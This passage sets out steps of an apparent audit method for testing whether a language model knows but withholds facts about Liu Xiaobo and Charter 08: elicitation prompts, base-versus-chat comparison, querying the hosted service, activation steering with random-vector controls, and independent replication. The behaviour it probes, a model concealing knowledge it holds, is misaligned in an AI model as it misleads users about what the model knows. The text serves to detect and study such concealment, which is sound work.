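3. **Look for the missing knowledge.** Truthful examples and plain text completion come first, then fine-tuning on unrelated data if those fail. The best evidence would be details that are hard to guess, such as the fact that Charter 08 took inspiration from Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. The auditor asks the same kinds of question about an invented dissident to see how often the model makes up a plausible story. Success would show that the model knows what it normally withholds. Failure would leave ignorance as a possibility.

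4. **Compare the base model.** Both versions get the same questions in chat format and as plain text. If the base model gives the facts in both formats and the post-trained model loses them in chat, post-training introduced the suppression. If the base model already prefers the official account, pretraining is at least partly responsible. Without a published base model, the auditor can't separate the two this way.

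5. **Query the developer's service.** This step shows what ordinary users receive on that date. A block that appears only on the service points to a filter, hidden instructions or a different model. The downloaded file can't reveal which.

6. **Intervene on the hidden states.** The auditor computes a direction from 15 of the questions about Liu and their controls, then steers with it at several strengths on the other 15. Random vectors of the same length serve as a comparison. If accurate answers increase steadily with the dose, and the random vectors have no such effect, the direction influences the suppression. If the model only stops refusing, or starts describing Havel's arrest as Liu's, the intervention has changed the behaviour without restoring the facts. Testing the same direction on questions about Tibet would show whether its influence extends beyond Liu.

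7. **Have someone else repeat it.** The auditor publishes the checksum, questions, code and every answer. A second auditor first reruns the original questions on the same file, which can expose mistakes in the code or the scoring. New questions about Liu, written without seeing the first set, then test whether the finding depends on the original wording.
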